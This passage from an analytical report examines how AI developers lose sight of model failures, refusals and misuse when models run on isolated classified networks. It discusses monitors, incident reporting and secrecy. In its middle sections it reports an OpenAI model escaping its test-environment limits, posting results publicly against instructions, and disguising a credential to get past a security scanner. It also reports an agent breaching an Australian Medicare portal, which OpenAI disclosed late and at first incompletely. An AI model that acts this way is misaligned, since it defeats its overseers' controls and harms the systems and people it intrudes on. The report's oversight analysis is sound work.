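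People also tend to put off switching until they have to. Even though the Secretary had ordered Claude's removal, the deadline slipped by a month, and some staff were planning to switch back. Without a deadline, an office with a working product and no budget to rebuild it could stay on the same version until the hardware fails.

Dependence on one model makes any forced retirement riskier because users have no tested replacement. Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, whatever one thinks of the dispute with Anthropic. He was worried about a supplier falling behind, but the same dependence also makes it hard to retire a version quickly.

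A fixed retirement date makes sense only if the agency has time to test the replacement first. Microsoft's 30-day overlap is probably too short for work where a wrong answer could cost lives. An agency could keep the old version in service until the new one passes the agency's tests, with a final date that only a senior official can extend. It should end the overlap early if the old version has a serious fault that nobody can fix. After retirement, the agency could store the old weights offline, which costs little, so that analysts can check past results or return to the model in an emergency.

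## What developers cannot see inside an isolated network

An agency deciding whether to keep or retire a model version can review how it has performed on the agency's own network. The developer usually lacks this data because telemetry stays inside the network, so it learns about the model's failures only from people who are willing and allowed to describe them.

### What a connected service reveals

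A developer can learn a great deal about its commercial service, within the limits of its privacy terms and contracts. Some customers don't let it keep or read their prompts. In the table, "Inferred" means that the answer follows from the lack of a connection.

| Information | What a developer can learn from it | On an isolated network |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | What went wrong, in the user's own words | Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts |
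| Refusals | Which legitimate work the model turns down | Reach the developer only if someone reports them (inferred) |
| Filter alerts | Attempts to get around the safeguards | Claude Gov records risk scores, but Anthropic cannot read them |
| Patterns of misuse | Several accounts trying the same trick | Invisible to the developer (inferred) |
| Crashes | Flaws in the serving system | The host sees them and may pass them on (inferred) |
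| Agents' action logs | What the model did, step by step | Stay inside (inferred) |

The entries on Claude come from the California court order and may not apply to other models. OpenAI says it runs its own safeguards on classified networks and has cleared staff, so it may see more than Anthropic does.

Crashes are the easiest problem to report, since a host can send the developer an error code without quoting anyone's prompt. Refusals are harder to report. On a commercial service, a developer might notice that a new version refuses 3% of chemistry questions when the old one refused 1%. On an isolated network, an intelligence analyst who gets a refusal may just reword the question or do the work by hand, and nobody outside the network will count the refusal.

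Developers also search old records for problems they didn't know to look for at the time. In October 2026 Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" for break-ins at Australian government websites and found none, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Anthropic can't run a search like that on the Pentagon's classified prompts.

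### Claude Gov's risk scores

Claude Gov's monitor can score a prompt for risk but not block it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found only that Anthropic has no access to the scores. Palantir, the cloud host or the Pentagon may be able to read them, and the monitor is useful only if one of them does. If the number of high scores jumped from 20 a day to 200, an employee might be misusing the model, a new team might have started legitimate work on hacking tools, or a collected document might contain hidden instructions. Anthropic wouldn't know about the increase, while someone who could open the prompts would probably know the cause within an hour.

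Anthropic also can't check whether the scores suit military work. In January 2026 the usage policy for its Pentagon partners permitted offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and certain intelligence collection. A request for help breaking into a computer, which is a warning sign on a commercial service, may be routine for a military cyber unit. If the monitor gives such routine requests high scores, real misuse will be hard to find among them, and only someone who can read the prompts can correct the scoring.

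### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes what a developer can do when it sees how its model behaves in use. The company had given some of its staff access to a model that could work alone for very long periods, and the model then misbehaved in several ways that existing tests had missed.

In one case, the model got around the limits of its test environment and posted its results on a public website, although OpenAI had told it to post them only on an internal chat system. Earlier models had given up when they reached those limits. In another case, the model disguised a login credential to get past a security scanner while trying to obtain other systems' private answers. Many safety controls judge one action at a time, and OpenAI found that each step could look acceptable even when the whole sequence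 was leading to an outcome nobody would have approved.

OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It found that the model was worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained it to do better. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session and alert the user. When staff replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it reported no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

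This is the company's own account, and it doesn't quantify "considerably more." The method is still informative, because almost every step depended on a record of what the model had done. Staff on an isolated network could also pause a model if they noticed the problem, and could replay the incidents on their own copy. But they couldn't retrain a closed model, and the developer couldn't write tests based on incidents it had never heard of.

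### The Medicare breach

A developer can also miss a serious failure despite holding complete records. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. It had asked the model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions, which the model was supposed to do using published figures, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

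OpenAI didn't notice the Medicare breach for weeks. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages tabled in parliament, reports that the company's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, by reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI had started that review only because its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. After documenting the breach, it took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.

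The agency had missed the break-in too, although it happened on the agency's own system. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agrees that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

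Even then, OpenAI's first description was incomplete. Its email said the review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. OpenAI apologized publicly on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia*. According to IT-Online, its statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more between the email and the apology. A developer that had to rely on a customer's first report would have no logs to correct it with.

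The case weakens the claim that a developer with telemetry would catch failures quickly. OpenAI had the data but didn't look at it for weeks. Kwon told the inquiry that the company now monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm for improper internet use. He said this had let OpenAI warn New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC. The email to Services Australia had come 83 days after the breach.

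An agent on an isolated network couldn't have reached the Medicare portal, but it might enter systems inside that network without permission. If nobody there reads the logs, the agency will be in the position OpenAI was in that June.

### How rarely a developer would hear of a failure

Suppose a model fails seriously once in every million requests. A commercial service with 100 million requests a day would average 100 such failures a day, while an isolated network with 50,000 requests a day would average one every 20 days. If the developer learns of one in ten of the failures on the isolated network, it will hear of one every 200 days on average.

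These numbers are invented, but one in ten is not especially pessimistic. The user has to recognize the failure and choose to report it, and an official has to clear the report to leave the network. If each of these three steps happens half the time, the developer learns of one failure in eight.

The table shows how the reporting rate affects what a developer hears, assuming that failures occur at random and each version is in use for 120 days.

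| Share of failures reported | Average time between reports | Chance of no report in 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 200 days | 55% |
| 1 in 2 | 40 days | 5% |
| All | 20 days | 0.2% |

Suppose a new version fails twice as often. The commercial service has about 200 failures on the first day instead of 100. Chance moves the daily count by about 10, so a developer that detects the failures will see the change almost at once. On the isolated network, where one failure in ten is reported, the developer still has a 30% chance of receiving no failure reports during the version's 120 days.

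A report may also be about a model that the developer has already replaced, which makes the evidence less useful. At the May hearing in Washington, Judge Katsas said that AI three months later would be "totally different", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), though that overstates how much a typical new version changes.

Most of the gap in this example comes from the number of requests. The commercial service handles 2,000 times as many as the isolated network, so even perfect telemetry from the network would add little to what the developer already knows about a failure that occurs on both. The developer loses much more information about failures that only classified work triggers, because they never occur on the commercial service. If such a failure affects one request in 100,000, the network has one every two days and the developer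 hears of one every 20 days.

### What developers and their customers lose

The first thing developers lose is evidence they need to fix the model. Anthropic could work on the CDC's trouble with refusals because the company heard about it, but complaints from a classified network may never reach Anthropic. Even if one does, engineers can do little with "the model refuses too much" if they can't see any of the refused prompts. For the same reason, Anthropic's record of purely positive feedback on performance from government customers could mean that Claude worked well or that few complaints left the networks.

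Developers also can't check whether their safeguards work in military use. Observing the commercial service is a poor substitute, because Anthropic's commercial policy is stricter and the Pentagon's users may be doing things it forbids. According to the court order, the risk of a model departing from its trainers' goals is greater when it acts with little or no human supervision. If an agency lets models act this way, logs of their actions would be the most useful evidence, but also among the most sensitive, because they show what the agency was doing.

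Misuse is more contentious. Anthropic could not directly see whether the Pentagon kept to the company's two red lines. The Pentagon can answer that policing its own staff is its job, and it has the logs to do so. That works when an employee breaks the Pentagon's rules, but less well when the Pentagon itself opposes the limit, because the officials who would have to report a breach have little reason to.

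Isolation can also keep other customers from learning about faults. Information Age reported that OpenAI told more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents in which its agents took unintended actions. OpenAI could warn them because it had the records. If an intelligence agency is the first to find a dangerous fault and keeps it secret, neither a hospital using the same model nor another agency on a different cloud gets a warning.

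### Substitutes for direct sight

Cleared engineers working on site can see things their colleagues outside cannot. Anthropic says it offered the Pentagon "continuing support from our engineers" during the move away from Claude, but support doesn't necessarily include permission to read logs. Even with permission, an engineer who read a random 200 of the example network's 50,000 daily requests would find one of its one-in-a-million failures about once every 14 years. If a monitor put most of the failures among the 200 highest scores, the engineer could find most of them by reading those requests instead. Claude Gov's risk scores could be used this way if the Pentagon let a cleared engineer read them.

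Software could do much of the log review. Information Age reported that OpenAI is using its models to search about 50 petabytes of data for past incidents, with around 7,000 specialized chips and at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. An isolated network would have far less data to search. If it handles 50,000 requests a day and each leaves a 100-kilobyte log, a year's logs come to about 1.8 terabytes, roughly 1/27,000 of the amount OpenAI is searching. A second model inside the network could read all of these logs and refer suspicious cases to a person. It might miss the same problems as the first model, so staff should also check a random sample by hand.

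Neither method gets information to the developer's main engineering team, since cleared staff can't take a secret prompt back to the office. Someone has to write a report that leaves out the secret content. It could include the fingerprint of the model files, the kind of task, the kind of failure, how often it occurred and whether staff could reproduce it. For example, an engineer could learn that the model dropped the word "not" from four of 50 translations without learning who was speaking.

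Sometimes the classified content itself causes the failure. A model might fail only when a report names a particular weapon, so removing the name would hide the cause from the developer. Agency staff could then write an unclassified imitation of the prompt, with an invented weapon and a fictional source document, and test it on the isolated copy of the model. If the failure appears again, they can send the developer the whole imitation prompt.

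The developer can try that prompt on its own copy of the same version, unless the agency has trained its copy further on classified data. It won't always see the same result. OpenAI warned that its replays didn't always reproduce the original misbehavior, partly because of randomness and partly because staff couldn't reconstruct the setting exactly. An agency imitating a classified setting from the outside would have more trouble, especially with an agent that takes hundreds of steps.

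The government can also run its own evaluations of the model. Unlike the developer, it has the real documents and knows what a good answer looks like. The Pentagon and its contractors already test new Claude models before deployment, and they could keep testing them afterward. But OpenAI's tests missed the misbehavior that led it to pause its model, and the company concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. Government testing is a good way to confirm and measure a known fault, but reviewing real use is better for finding unknown ones.

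The most promising approach is to review the problem inside the network and then send the developer a sanitized report, with an imitation prompt attached where possible. This gives the developer something it can act on and lets the agency decide what leaves the network. It also takes time from people who understand both the model and the classification rules, who are probably scarce.

### Who collects failures and who must report them

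NIST's SP 800-53 catalog includes a control that requires staff to report suspected incidents to the agency's own incident-response team within a period the agency sets. The agency passes incident information to the authorities it has named. An extension of the control requires the agency to share incident information with the supplier of the affected product, but it applies to a classified system only if the agency has selected it for that system.

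NIST wrote these rules for security incidents, such as a break-in or a stolen password. They would clearly cover an agent that opens files it has no permission to read, but might not cover a model that mistranslates an intercepted message. An analyst who notices the mistranslation may correct the text without reporting the error. An agency that wants to know about such errors has to tell its staff to report them and give them a way to do so.

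Anthropic can also get feedback during evaluations, when it responds to the Pentagon's requests. It can learn about faults this way before a version enters use, but that depends on what the evaluators choose to report.

Australia is considering a legal duty to report cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome one. The duty would naturally fall on the developer in a case like the Medicare breach, where OpenAI had the evidence and the government had been told nothing. On a classified network, the agency or its host has the evidence, so they would have to report incidents to the developer, or to a government office that decides what the developer may know.

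The Australian case also shows how a report can be slow to reach the right people. OpenAI sent its email to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody at Services Australia saw it for almost 36 hours. Information Age reported that the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email. Agencies and developers could avoid some of these delays by naming in advance the people who will send and receive reports, and making sure they have the right clearances.

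Kwon said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts first, and that it had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). An agency could do the same by sending a two-line warning on the first day and a fuller report after an official has reviewed it. The developer could then at least check whether other customers had seen the same fault.

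### The government's case for secrecy

The Pentagon has good reasons for withholding its logs from developers. A prompt can reveal what an analyst suspects, which sources an agency has and where an operation may take place. Even someone who sees only the number of requests may guess that something is about to happen in a country if requests about it triple in a week. A list of the model's failures would also be valuable to an adversary, and it would be easier to steal from a company's office than from a classified network.

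In its first response to Anthropic's lawsuits, the government argued that giving the company access to the Pentagon's warfighting infrastructure would "introduce unacceptable risk" into the department's supply chains, TribLive reported. That argument concerned a supplier's access in general and did not address failure data, but officials who distrust a company are unlikely to want to tell it where its model fails in combat.

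They may also fear that a supplier will use what it learns to judge the operation. The Pentagon held it against Anthropic that one of the company's executives had asked about an operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability to do the task, the task's legality or something else. A developer that can't see its model in use has to ask such questions to learn whether the model is working, and after this dispute other suppliers may hesitate to ask.

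Most of these objections apply to prompts, logs and direct access, and much less to a report that agency staff write and an official clears. A unit can tell a manufacturer that a rifle jams in fine sand without saying where it was fighting. The comparison is imperfect because a language model's failure often depends on the exact words of the prompt, but an imitation prompt can include many of those words. Officials can hide the pace of operations by sending reports in monthly batches, though this delays fixes, and send urgent warnings only for faults that endanger people.

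Secrecy is easiest to justify when describing a fault would reveal a method or a target. Hiding other faults from the developer also hurts the Pentagon, which needs the company to fix them in the next version. The developer is better placed to investigate why a model fails, but it can learn of the failure only from people inside the network.
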